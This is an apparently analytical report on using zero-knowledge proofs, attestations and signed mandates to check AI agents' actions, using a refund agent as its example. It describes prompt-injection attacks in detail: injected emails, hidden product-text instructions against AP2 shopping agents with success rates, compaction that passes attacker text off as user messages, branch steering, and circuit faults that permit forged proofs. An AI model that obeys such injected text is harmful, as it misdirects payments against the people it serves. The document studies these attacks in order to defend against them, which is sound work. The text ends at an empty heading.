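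The 32-bit figures in Gopalakrishna's abstract are for one range statement, although the abstract presents them as covering a whole threshold check, which needs two. Two separate proofs would take about 12.4 milliseconds to make and 2 to verify, and would occupy 1,216 bytes. Combining them should reduce the size to 672 bytes, according to the formula for Bulletproofs. Even two separate proofs would be fast enough for an agent to prove every refund as it goes.

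In the case study, a trading agent proves that a client's $7.35 million order is under a $10 million cap without disclosing the amount. The system behaved as intended in eleven adversarial experiments. It refused to prove that a $12.5 million order was under the cap, rejected altered proofs, replayed proofs and unsigned rules, and detected an edited log entry. None of 2,000 random attempts to forge part of a digit-by-digit proof succeeded. Gopalakrishna describes the forgery test as a sanity check on the software, since the security argument comes from the underlying cryptography. Nineteen further checks on two protocols that agents use to call tools and each other also passed.

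These figures were measured. An earlier proposal, the Aegis Protocol (2025), also proves compliance over private data, but according to Gopalakrishna its evaluation is a simulation that draws proving times from a probability distribution. Its timings are therefore assumed and aren't evidence of how long proving takes.

### Why an injected agent can't prove a false predicate

Suppose text injected through the customer's email takes complete control of the agent. The agent can then falsely write "I checked, and this refund is within the limit" about a $210 refund. If another agent accepts that assurance, the attack succeeds, because the injected text controls the message that was supposed to provide the check.

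The attacker can't get a valid proof the same way. Soundness holds against any prover with realistic computing power, even if the attacker also controls the proving program and chooses all its random numbers. To prove that a commitment to 210 satisfies the limit, they would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem or find a weakness in the hash function, and persuasive text doesn't help with either. The verifier contains no model to persuade, because it is ordinary code that checks equations.

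The attacker can still request an undeserved $149 refund, or commit to $149 when the true amount is $210, because the proof covers only the committed value. They can also stop the agent from producing proofs, which would keep honest customers from getting their refunds.

### A whole policy in a virtual machine

A range proof covers only one comparison. Proving all three refund rules and checking a manager's signature on an approval would require a much larger custom-built proof. With a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, the developer instead writes the policy as an ordinary program, and the machine runs it and proves that the program gave this output.

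Wei, Borisov and colleagues (2026), in *Prezta*, use one to control access to industrial equipment, such as relays in electrical substations. These devices are often too weak to evaluate complicated access rules. In Prezta, the person requesting access does the work:

1. A policy authority compiles the access policy into a program and signs a short fingerprint of its machine code.
2. The person requesting access runs the program on the request and a signed identity token, inside a virtual machine called RISC Zero. This produces a proof.
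3. The device checks the proof against the fingerprint and decides whether to grant access.

If the person changes the program to skip a rule, the fingerprint no longer matches. The authority can change the policy by signing a new fingerprint, without updating the device's software. A refund desk could work similarly, with the agent's side producing the proof and the payment gateway verifying it.

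Proving takes about 14 seconds for some policies and 28 for others on a machine with 16 virtual processors. The times fall into two groups because RISC Zero rounds the length of each computation up to a power of two. Even an empty program takes 3.8 seconds to prove. Verifying a proof takes about 15 milliseconds, and a proof is about 250 kilobytes.

The most demanding policy originally took almost 22 minutes to prove. Built-in instructions for checking signatures reduced this to 176 seconds, and preparing the policy's text patterns in advance reduced it to 27. Checking the signature on the identity token still takes up much of the proving time. Without it, 89% of the policies take about 7 seconds. A customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice a 28-second delay, but it would greatly slow an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls an hour.

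Prezta relies on its proofs being sound and quick to check. It doesn't use zero knowledge, despite the technology's name. Wei and colleagues leave replay attacks to other mechanisms, so a shop would have to add its own nonces. The device also has to check for itself any public facts used in the proof, such as the time, because a dishonest prover can run the correct program on a false time and get a valid proof. For refunds, the gateway would have to check the total already refunded against its own ledger.

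### Proving what a guardrail model did

Some rules call for judgement, such as whether an email looks like an attempted fraud. A shop might have a guardrail model make that judgement, then prove that the model ran correctly. NiyamAI, a system that Katkar and colleagues presented in August 2026, takes this approach. According to Gopalakrishna, an isolated judge model examines each tool call, which proceeds only if there is a proof that the judge ran correctly. The proof hides the judge's weights, but not the data in the call. It also requires a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates secret parameters and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

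It takes a long time to prove a model's computation because the proof has to account for every arithmetic step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. In 2024, the zkLLM system took around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model. When Anchuri and colleagues ran zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model with a consumer graphics card, proving took 388 seconds and verification took 2.4 seconds.

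| What the proof covers | System | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit range | Gopalakrishna's gateway | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes |
| A whole access policy, with a signed token | Prezta | 14 or 28 s | 14–15.5 ms | 238–250 KB |
| One inference by a 7-billion-parameter model | zkLLM, rerun in 2026 | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 KB |

The hardware differs between rows, but not nearly enough to explain why proving times differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

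A more recent paper, *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026), splits a language model into layers, proves each layer separately, and links the proofs through a chain of hashes, so several machines can work in parallel. The proofs for a 12-layer model total only about 83 kilobytes. But the largest complete layer that Wang measured was 128 numbers wide, and proving it took 94 seconds on one processor. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, is 768 wide. Wang extrapolates that proving it would take about 14 minutes with one graphics processor, or two minutes with twelve. Wang intends the method for audits and high-stakes decisions that can wait minutes, and rules out live conversation.

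noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a single processor core. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take over 41 hours to prove. A guardrail that replies only "safe" or "unsafe" needs far fewer tokens, so a cost per token is less discouraging for guardrails than for chatbots. But noze notes that the preprint doesn't describe its experimental set-up, so the figure is weak evidence.

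### What the cheaper schemes assume

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much faster check that doesn't verify every step. The host commits to every intermediate value the model computed. The verifier then picks a random path from the network's output back to its input and checks that each value on the path follows from the previous layer and the model's published weights. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and verifying takes 12.4, but the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes.

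This relies on the assumption that two neural networks that behave very differently also differ internally in enough places for a random path to reveal it. The assumption held in experiments on an image classifier and two versions of Llama 2. The formal guarantee only covers a host that secretly runs a substantially different model, not one that runs any model and then invents intermediate values to fit the answer it wants. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of inventing such values, and all failed. This is encouraging, but many defences against prompt injection also looked strong on this kind of evidence until someone tried better attacks.

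The uncovered case is the important one for a guardrail, because a dishonest host doesn't need a very different model if it can change a single "unsafe" to "safe".

Random checks are more useful when there are many of them. Suppose each check had a 50% chance of exposing a host that always cheats. Ten independent checks would expose it with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%, and a heavy fine might then be enough to deter cheating. But a single fraudulent refund of $10,000 might face only one check. The method also reveals some of the model's weights and internal values, so it isn't zero knowledge.

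*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) has a service rerun the model on the recorded input instead of proving the model's computation. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the new output is close enough to the recorded one without revealing either. The proof takes 174 to 750 milliseconds to generate. However, it doesn't show that the declared model produced the new output, so the auditor has to trust the service. A dishonest service could pass the check by copying the recorded output.

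### A correct proof of a wrong verdict

Even a complete proof of inference wouldn't make the guardrail right. Compare these two statements about a refund request:

- "The refund is at most $200."
- "Model *M* returned 'safe' when given this email."

If the refund is $210, the first statement is false and nobody can prove it. If an injected email fools the model into returning "safe", the second statement is still true, and anyone who runs the model honestly can prove it. The proof would stop a host from lying about the verdict but, like a hardware attestation, it would not catch the guardrail's mistakes.

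A shop can still use such a guardrail safely if it combines it with the exact rules in the right way. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves a simple result about this. Let *D* be the event that the exact check accepts a bad refund, and *J* the event that the model does. If a refund needs both to accept, then

Pr[*D* and *J*] ≤ Pr[*D*],

however inaccurate or manipulated the model is. An attacker who fools the model gains nothing beyond what the exact check already allowed, although one who makes it reject everything can block honest refunds. If either acceptance is enough, the inequality reverses, and the model becomes a way around the exact check. The shop should therefore never let a "safe" verdict excuse a refund that breaks the formula, even if the verdict comes with a perfect proof.

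### Policies that nobody can read

A shop might want to keep part of its policy secret, because if it publishes its rules for detecting fraud, fraudsters can design claims that avoid them. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) proposes a standard for this situation on Ethereum, a public blockchain that can run programs and hold money. The standard was still a draft in August 2026.

The policy's operator first publishes a hash of its secret rules. When an agent proposes an action, the operator's software evaluates the rules privately and produces a proof that they allow it. A blockchain program called the *guard* verifies the proof before the action executes. The proof specifies the agent, the exact action, an expiry time and the only account permitted to use the proof. Without the account restriction, anyone who saw the pending proof could use it first. A single-use number prevents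 the agent from acting twice on one permission.

Fatonie and colleagues require one fixed proof program that reads the secret rules as data, so the operator only has to publish a new hash when the rules change. If each set of rules were compiled into its own program, the guards would need updating after every change. Old rules can remain valid for a grace period while the new hash reaches other blockchains. During that period, a permission the operator has withdrawn may still work unless the operator revokes the whole policy.

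The verifier learns from such a proof only that the rules behind the published hash allowed this action, not whether those rules are any good. Fatonie and colleagues point out that an operator whose only rule is "always allow" can produce valid proofs for every action. The proof also doesn't establish equal treatment, because a secret rule could contain an exception for the operator's friends. An agent whose request is refused can't tell whether the rule was harsh or wrongly applied.

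The published hash is still useful if someone trustworthy eventually reads the rules. The operator can give them to an auditor, who hashes them and confirms they were the rules in force. The operator must therefore keep every old version. A very short policy also needs random padding, because otherwise an outsider could guess the limit by hashing $100, $101 and so on until one matched. If the operator will never show the rules to anyone, Fatonie and colleagues recommend treating it as "an unaccountable oracle with extra steps".

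A shop can reduce the problem by keeping less of its policy secret. It could publish the three refund rules, keep only its extra fraud rules secret, and require a refund to satisfy both sets. The secret rules could then block more refunds but never allow one that broke the public rules, by the same logic as in *Bounded Loops*.

The standard's reference code is also at an early stage. It includes a working proof program with its own tests, but the guard's tests use a stand-in for the proof verifier. These tests show that the guard correctly handles expired, repeated and mismatched permissions, but they don't show that it rejects a forged proof.

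### When the proof system is unsound

All these guarantees assume that nobody can prove a false statement. Small programming mistakes can break that assumption even when the underlying mathematics is secure. Many of these mistakes are in the *circuit*, the set of equations that a proof has to satisfy. If an equation is missing, the prover can use values that the designer meant to rule out.

| Fault | Consequence | Repair |
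|---|---|---|
| The circuit doesn't force each binary digit to be 0 or 1 | −10 can pass as a digit, so a $210 refund gets a proof that it is within $200 | Prove that every digit is 0 or 1 |
| The program takes the decision "allow" as an input | The prover can approve any action | Compute the decision inside the program |
| The prover chooses the single-use number | One permission can pay out several times | Derive the number from the action, inside the program |
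| The program misreads the structure of a signed token | A customer could pass as a manager | Parse the whole token with a well-tested library |
| The Fiat–Shamir hash leaves out part of the statement | The prover can adjust the statement after learning the challenge, and may be able to prove something false | Hash the complete statement and its context |

Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi described the Fiat–Shamir fault in 2012, using the online voting system Helios as an example. Honest proofs still verify despite the fault, so ordinary tests pass and the mistake is easy to make. Faults in circuits are hard to notice for the same reason. Tests therefore need to include dishonest provers, as Gopalakrishna's do by replacing a binary digit with a 2.

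The virtual machine or the proof system can also have faults. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one would mean updating the verifier on every device. This is easy for a shop with one payment gateway, but much harder for industrial equipment, where upgrades can be decades apart.

Even after the repair, the shop may not know whether anyone exploited the fault, because a forged proof passes the old verifier and leaves a normal entry in the log, and the amount is hidden. The auditor can check for forgeries by asking the shop to reveal *v* and *r* for a random sample of past commitments. This discloses the amounts of those few refunds, but a commitment to $210 with an accepted proof that it is at most $200 would show that the fault had been exploited.

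## Making sure the proof rests on true inputs

Suppose the order record for the $149 lamp lists its price as $10,000. The agent requests a $10,000 refund, and the monitor finds that 0 + 10,000 ≤ 10,000, so the refund passes the shop's first rule. The third rule still requires an approval for anything above $200, but an approval is also a stored value, and someone who can change a price may be able to add one.

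Every kind of proof described so far would remain valid, because each takes the price as given.

Someone might alter the price between the order database and the monitor, which violates source integrity. Cryptography can do a lot about this. It can do very little if the database itself contains the wrong price, $10,000, because an employee mistyped it or an attacker got in. In that case source integrity holds, but the shop still loses the money.

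### Who can write each fact

The shop needs to know which people and programs can change each fact the check relies on, including those that were never meant to.

| Fact | Where the check should read it | Who else may be able to write it | Effect of a false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the order | Order database | Staff, a supplier's data import, an agent with database access | A $10,000 refund on a lamp |
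| Earlier refunds | Payment ledger | Staff who refund by hand in another system and leave the ledger out of date | A second $149 on the same order |
| Original card | Payment processor | The customer, if the shop reads an editable "card on file" instead | Money goes to a thief's card |
| Customer's identity | Login system | Anyone who can fake an email's sender | A stranger claims someone else's refund |
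| Manager's approval | Approval service | The agent, if the approval is only a sentence in its context | An unapproved $300 refund |
| Earlier instructions | Store of authenticated messages | A model that summarises the conversation | An attacker's request counts as the user's |
| Time | The gateway's own clock | Whoever runs the machine that reports it | An expired approval counts again |

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) builds this kind of list into the check. With each tool call, the agent submits structured claims about the call's purpose, effects and risk, and the policy that permits it. A checker compares these claims with facts that the server holds independently. The agent's claims can make the verdict stricter but never more lenient. If the server's own value is missing, the checker treats the claim as unknown and can't allow the call. If a person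 has to review the call, the server must look up the facts again before executing it, because a price or policy may have changed in the meantime.

In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the checker always gave the verdict they had specified. This shows that the software follows its rules. Their guarantee explicitly excludes cases where the source of facts is compromised, so it wouldn't prevent the $10,000 refund.

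### Tying a proof to the program that read the value

In Gopalakrishna's zero-knowledge gateway, a dishonest program can still commit to a refund of $149 when the true refund was $210. To prevent this, Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving program beside the authoritative record and have the record's owner sign the commitment. Otherwise, the source can sign the value it sends to the agent, but the agent then sees the value.

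Neither arrangement tells a distant verifier which program made the commitment. For that, Gopalakrishna combines the proof with a hardware attestation:

1. The gateway issues a nonce, the single-use number, with an expiry time.
2. A program inside an enclave reads the refund from the payment ledger and computes a commitment *C*.
3. The program obtains an attestation that contains *H*(*C* ‖ rule ‖ rule version ‖ nonce ‖ action). The attestation now commits to what the proof is about.
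4. The program hashes the whole attestation into the proof's challenge. The proof now commits to the attestation.
5. The gateway checks both, and compares the program's measurement with one that the people in charge of policy have signed.

Without the link in step 3, a fraudster could take a genuine attestation from some other refund, commit to $149 on their own laptop, and hash that attestation into their proof. The attestation and the proof would both verify, although the attested program never saw the $149. Without the link in step 4, someone could remove the proof's attestation or substitute another one for the same commitment, and the proof would still verify. A gateway that accepts unattested proofs could then accept it, or the log could record the wrong program. The link in step 3 seems more important because it connects the committed amount to the program that read it.

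Both parts must also use the same nonce. With two separate nonces, an attacker could combine a fresh attestation with an old proof that hasn't expired, or the reverse.

Gopalakrishna implemented this but tested it only with a mock attestation authority, whose signing key anyone can work out. The tests show that the steps fit together and that the gateway rejects mismatched parts, but Gopalakrishna says they don't establish any security property of the hardware. Real attestations would add several kilobytes to a 608-byte proof. Every rebuild of the program would also change its measurement, so the policy team would have to provide a new signature.

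The construction also identifies only the program, not its inputs. A program in an Amazon Nitro enclave has no network connection of its own, so it reaches the payment ledger through the host machine, which could replace $210 with $149 on the way. To prevent this, the program has to open an encrypted, authenticated connection to the ledger from inside the enclave. The certificate it uses to recognise the ledger must be part of the measured program, or the host could redirect the program to a fake ledger. The program should receive any password for the ledger only after proving its identity. The host can then delay the data or cut it off, but can't read or alter it. Gopalakrishna specifies this connection but hasn't measured it.

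### Proving which server sent the data

The authoritative record may belong to another company that has no interest in signing commitments. Suppose the shop's bank wants evidence that the card processor recorded a $149 payment. The shop can download the record over an ordinary encrypted web connection (TLS), but a saved copy proves nothing to the bank. Both sides of a TLS session share the keys that encrypt and authenticate the data, so the shop could forge the processor's response.

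TLSNotary and related schemes solve this by splitting the client's side of the connection between two parties. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes how an agent could use one:

1. The agent and a *notary* jointly open the connection to the processor's server. Neither can complete the session alone, and only the agent can read the data.
2. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript without having seen its contents.
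3. The agent reveals the parts it wants the bank to see, such as the line with the $149.
4. The bank checks those parts against the notary's signature and the server's identity.

The bank could act as the notary itself. An outside notary lets the shop show the same proof to several verifiers, but *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) warns that each verifier must then trust the notary completely. A notary that colludes with the shop can sign a transcript of a session that never happened.

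*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a version in which the agent records the session and proves in zero knowledge that the handshake was valid and that certain data appeared in the server's response. Those two facts aren't enough, because the agent holds the session keys after a valid handshake and could encrypt a false response. Something must also show that the encrypted data came from the server.

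Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only which server sent the data. If the processor's record is wrong, the proven data is wrong too. A shop that proves the contents of its own order page has authenticated only its own claim. If the agent downloads a customer's review from a well-known website, a valid proof also covers any instructions an attacker hid in the review, because they came from the named server. A system that trusts everything with a valid proof would treat the attacker's text as reliable.

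The shop could also mislead the bank by choosing what to reveal. It could show the line recording a $149 payment and hide the next line, which records that the processor has already returned the money. The bank therefore has to decide which fields it needs before the shop chooses what to reveal.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Some facts are decisions by people, such as a manager's approval of a refund. The most developed scheme for signing such decisions is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025 for agents that shop on a user's behalf. Work on the specification continues at FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys.

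Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy the lamp. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out the steps when the customer is present:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent drafts two *mandates*. The checkout mandate tells the merchant that the customer authorised the purchase, and the payment mandate does the same for the customer's wallet provider and the payment processor. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, so neither works for a different cart.
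3. A *trusted surface*, such as a confirmation screen that no language model controls, shows the mandates to the customer and obtains their consent. Only then does it start the signing.
4. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the checkout it signed, and takes the payment.

If the customer won't be present, they sign *open* mandates in advance. These set limits, such as a budget, and name the agent's public key. The agent later signs the *closed* mandates for a particular cart, and the merchant and wallet provider check that these mandates stay within the limits.

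If the screen displays the mandate faithfully, the signature shows that the customer approved this lamp, at this price, from this merchant. It doesn't show why the agent chose the lamp or whether it told the customer the truth. According to AP2, the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the customer wants. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

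### Mandates under prompt injection

In an early test, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026, *Whispers of Wealth*) built a shopping agent on AP2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the instruction, and every mandate stayed cryptographically valid. The test was small and used only one shopping request, but it shows that the signatures don't prevent this attack.

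*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a much larger test, run in September on the unmodified sample code for version 0.2. A malicious merchant controlled the product text and tried three attacks.

| What the merchant's text does | What the signatures cover | Success rate | With the proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to look up another user's payment methods | Nothing, because the lookup comes before any mandate | 90% | Blocked |
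| Tells the agent to add an item, raise a price or redirect the payment | The altered cart | 56% | Blocked |
| Claims that the cheaper product is discontinued and a dearer one replaces it | The dearer product, exactly as listed | 73.3% | Customer asked to confirm |

The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample's default model, and the third is for its successor. The third attack succeeded against the older model only 23.3% of the time. Louck and colleagues had also refined the wording over several rounds against the undefended agent, so a casual attacker would do worse. Against one model from another company, the third attack succeeded 1.2% of the time, which suggests that training can help.

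AP2's limits might have restricted some of these attacks, but the sample agent for customers who are present leaves them empty, so nothing can violate them. The sample agent for absent customers does set a price range and a list of permitted payees.

Louck and colleagues' defence, A-VIP, replaces the customer's identifier with a single-use token tied to their login session, so the agent can't name another account. It also saves each listing as the agent displayed it, and rejects a cart whose items, prices or payee differ from the saved listings. These checks don't try to recognise malicious text. They blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchase.

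Such checks can't detect the third attack, because the customer asked for a lamp, the listing showed two, and the cart contains one of them at the correct price. If the customer set no budget, A-VIP asks them to confirm the more expensive lamp. They may well do so, because they have also read that the cheaper one is discontinued. Only an independent record of the merchant's stock would show that this claim is false.

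A manager's approval has the same weakness. Suppose a manager approves a $300 refund for a returned coat, and the approval screen shows the agent's summary, "Photos confirm a torn lining", which came from an injected email. The manager's signature is genuine, but it shows only that they approved $300 on this order to this card, not what the photos show. The shop can reduce the risk by having the screen load the order, amount, card and photos from its own systems and mark the agent's summary as unverified, so that the manager can check the summary against the photos.

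### Signing the prompts

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, apply signatures earlier, to the instructions an agent works from. In their system, the user's request becomes a signed root prompt with a policy attached. When the agent derives a new prompt from it, such as "look up order 5512", the new prompt carries the signatures of its parent and of the root. Its permissions are

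allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation),

and it inherits everything that any of the three denies. An intersection is never larger than the sets it comes from, so permissions can only shrink from one prompt to the next. If the root prompt denies access to passwords, no chain of derived prompts can restore it. A second mechanism keeps the history of the agent's context in a hash chain.

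The paper claims 100% detection and no false positives across six "exhaustive" categories of attack. The evidence is thin, because the paper gives one representative attack for each category, doesn't say how many attacks or legitimate requests the system faced, and defers the full evaluation to appendices that would follow "upon acceptance". Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason to be sceptical of any perfect score from tests that don't include attackers who adapt to the defence.

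The cryptography also does not cover one of the six categories. An attacker might rephrase "find the passwords" as "find the authentication files". To catch this, the system uses a model to score how far the agent has drifted from the user's request. Rajagopalan and Rao classify this layer as advisory.

The signatures and hash chain protect text from later changes, but they don't stop malicious text from being recorded. If a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to refund $149 that the customer isn't owed, the chain records the email correctly, and an agent that follows the instruction signs a refund request that its permissions allow. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method doesn't verify intent or stop the misuse of legitimate permissions. The guarantee that permissions never grow is still useful, but it doesn't mean that every attack will be detected.

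### Permissions after a conversation is summarised

A request can be authentic when it arrives and change later. Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long conversation approaches the limit, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called *compaction*. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

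Systems such as Progent have a model write the agent's policy from the user's request. Compaction undermines them because the latest "user message" is then a summary that another model wrote, and it may include text from emails and documents.

Fei and colleagues tested this with a rent payment. The user gives the landlord's account number and then asks what a notice says. The notice, which the attacker wrote, states a different account number as plain information. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When the policy came from the summary, it permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), which fell to 59% when a stronger model wrote the policy. When the policy came from the user's own messages, it never permitted the payment.

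When the attacker planted an instruction, two recent models that wrote the summaries flagged it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the account number. But an account number in a notice looks ordinary, and the models rarely flagged it.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Consider any system that sees only text, with nothing else to show who wrote which part. Let *p*(genuine) be the probability that it permits a payment to the account in a genuine record, and *p*(forged) the probability for a forged one. Then

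*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forgeries. An attacker who copies the format of genuine notices exactly can bring TV down to 0.

Their remedy is to give the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary. The policy writer receives only the user's original messages, through a gate that makes three checks:

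- Each message carries a cryptographic tag from when it arrived. Otherwise, an attacker could insert a forged message.
- A second tag covers the whole list in order. Otherwise, an attacker could repeat an old request.
- The number of messages matches the number received. Otherwise, an attacker could leave out a cancellation.

If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions. An attacker can therefore block the agent but can't influence its policy, as long as the agent can't access the secret keys and no attacker can write to the user's channel.

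In 40 attacked runs on AgentDojo, 7 attacks succeeded when the policy came from the summary. None succeeded when the gate was in place and the agent read the summary. The agent also completed 13 tasks instead of 9, and 19 when the software also presented the summary as a tool result instead of a user message. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026, so that its reviewing component no longer attributes summaries to the user. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle, and it worked as well as the gate while the conversation stayed inside one program. It failed when the conversation passed through a file the agent could edit, because it accepted old messages that an attacker had copied into that file. Memory files and reports from other agents carry the same risk if the software loads them as user messages.

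The gate treats everything in a user's message as the user's own words, including pasted text. If an employee pastes a customer's email containing hidden instructions into a message to the refund agent, the gate will authenticate those instructions too. The gate also can't help when the user refers to a document for a value, as in "pay the amount on the invoice", so the invoice's sender has to be authenticated separately. For refunds, the safest course is to keep approvals out of the conversation and have the monitor look them up in the approval service. A summary that includes "the manager approved $300" then has no effect.

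### Claims about physical facts

Some of the facts behind a refund come from outside any database. For example, the returns desk records a $30 allowance because someone saw a scratch on the lamp. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), announced in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wants to make claims about the physical world provable. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of an agent claiming that a supplier's parts meet a specification and have a low carbon footprint, when the records that would confirm this are confidential. CCTI plans to use attestations to bind data to its sources, then combine the attestations into proofs that don't disclose the records.

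This is still a research aim, and CCTI presents the benefit to agents as a hypothesis. A sensor's signature could show that a reading came from a particular device, but someone could still put the device in the wrong place. A signed photo of the lamp might show a real scratch without showing whether the customer made it.

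## Finding the harm that a valid proof still allows

Suppose the shop meets all four premises behind a proof that survives injection: its formula matches the policy, every refund passes the check, the facts are true and the proof system is sound. A customer whose $149 lamp arrived intact can still claim by email that it arrived smashed, and hide a line in the email telling the agent to skip any questions. If the agent refunds $149 to the original card, the refund satisfies all three rules and its proof is valid, but the shop has lost $149 to a false claim.

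A valid proof can still allow harm because a policy only rules things out. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) constrains what an agent's model can output, but the model decides everything that the policy doesn't restrict. An attacker who can't break the rules can still influence those decisions.

### What benchmarks count as success

Most tests of prompt injection don't measure whether the agent broke a policy. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, pair an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, run the agent in a simulated environment, and then have a short program inspect the result. They report three figures:

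- the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack
- the share it completes under attack without harmful side effects
- the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal

A program judges success instead of a model, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model. But the program checks only whether the attacker's goal was met. One such goal is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris, and one ordinary task is to book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London. A policy that lets the agent book hotels may permit both.

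The program can also count an attack as successful when it did no real harm. Garby and colleagues describe a case where an agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, as it should, and the quotation contained the text that AgentDojo was searching for.

Newer studies mostly keep these criteria. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which compares 13 models, uses AgentDojo's own checks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) comes closer to what a shop needs because it counts any consequential tool call that differs from what the user's request authorises. However, it leaves out attacks that only stop the agent from working.

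Benchmarks with dishonest customers have a different limitation. In one *TACT-Bench* (2026) scenario, a simulated customer tries to get a refund as a gift card sent to a new email address, which the shop hasn't approved. This refund would break the shop's rules, so a monitor could stop it. A customer who lies about damage and asks for a refund to their own card would be a harder test.

### How many attacks fit inside the policy

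Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, measure this more directly. In their system, built at Google, a model writes a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. To test a policy, they assume the attacker has complete control of the agent and check whether the policy permits any sequence of tool calls that reaches the attacker's goal.

On AgentDojo, between 4.8% and 6.8% of 949 attacks remained possible, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacker's goals involved the same tools as the user's task, 35.4% of 212 attacks remained possible. In one example, the user asks for a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants the summary to recommend hiring a candidate the interviewers rejected. The agent has to write the summary file anyway, so a rule about which files it may write doesn't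 prevent the attack.

| Why the policy permitted the attack | Share on AgentDojo | Share on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| The harm depended on what a text meant, or the user had told the agent to follow an outside document | 82.1% | 84% |
| The policy was looser than it needed to be | 1.8% | 16% |
| The policy left reading unrestricted | 16.1% | – |

These figures describe a worst case and don't predict how often attacks would succeed. Tiffany and colleagues assume the attacker fools every model that checks a text, but many real attacks would fail earlier. On AgentDojo, 36% of the attacks that remained possible share one goal, which only requires the agent to say a certain sentence. Still, tighter rules would have stopped only a small minority of the remaining attacks.

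Information-flow control has a similar limit. Garby and colleagues examined the few attacks that had succeeded against CaMeL, two other systems and their own agent, and the same two cases kept recurring. One was the quoted hotel review. In the other, the user tells the agent to make whatever payment is described in a file, and the attacker has replaced the file. Label tracking can block this only by stopping the agent from acting on any such file, including genuine ones.

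### Bad choices among permitted actions

In the case of the undeserved $149 refund, the policy allows the agent to pay or not to pay, and the agent chooses wrongly. Even if the agent's plan is fixed in advance, an attacker can cause this kind of mistake when the plan contains a choice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this *branch steering*. In its example, an advertisement contains a fake cookie pop-up. The agent's plan includes closing cookie pop-ups, so it clicks on the fake one and lands on the attacker's site. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, openly permits branch steering because a plan that never responds to outside data can't do much.

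The shop could add a rule that the agent may refund an order only after the returns desk has recorded damage. This would stop a customer from getting a refund merely by claiming that the lamp is smashed. But every honest customer would have to send the item back and wait, and for a cheap item the postage could exceed the refund.

A cap is less disruptive. The shop could give each customer one refund a year, up to $150, without requiring them to return the item. This limits how much each liar can take, though it doesn't identify them. Like the rule against repeated refunds, it needs a permanent record. It also needs a reliable way to tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

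Louck and colleagues tested a comparable rule for shopping agents, which requires the customer to confirm any purchase that costs more than the cheapest suitable product. The rule flagged all 68 purchases in which a merchant's false claim had misled the agent.

The same rule also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product. In the other eight, the customer had stated a budget. Adding a rule therefore causes little disruption when the user has already said something a program can check. The price rule would still miss a bad product sold at the lowest price.

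Requiring several independent pieces of evidence can also help. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) has a model assess each product review separately, so an instruction hidden in one review can't affect how the model reads the others. An attacker then has to control a large share of the reviews to change the overall result reliably. This helps less with refund claims, because the person who writes the claim usually also takes the photos.

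### False statements to the customer

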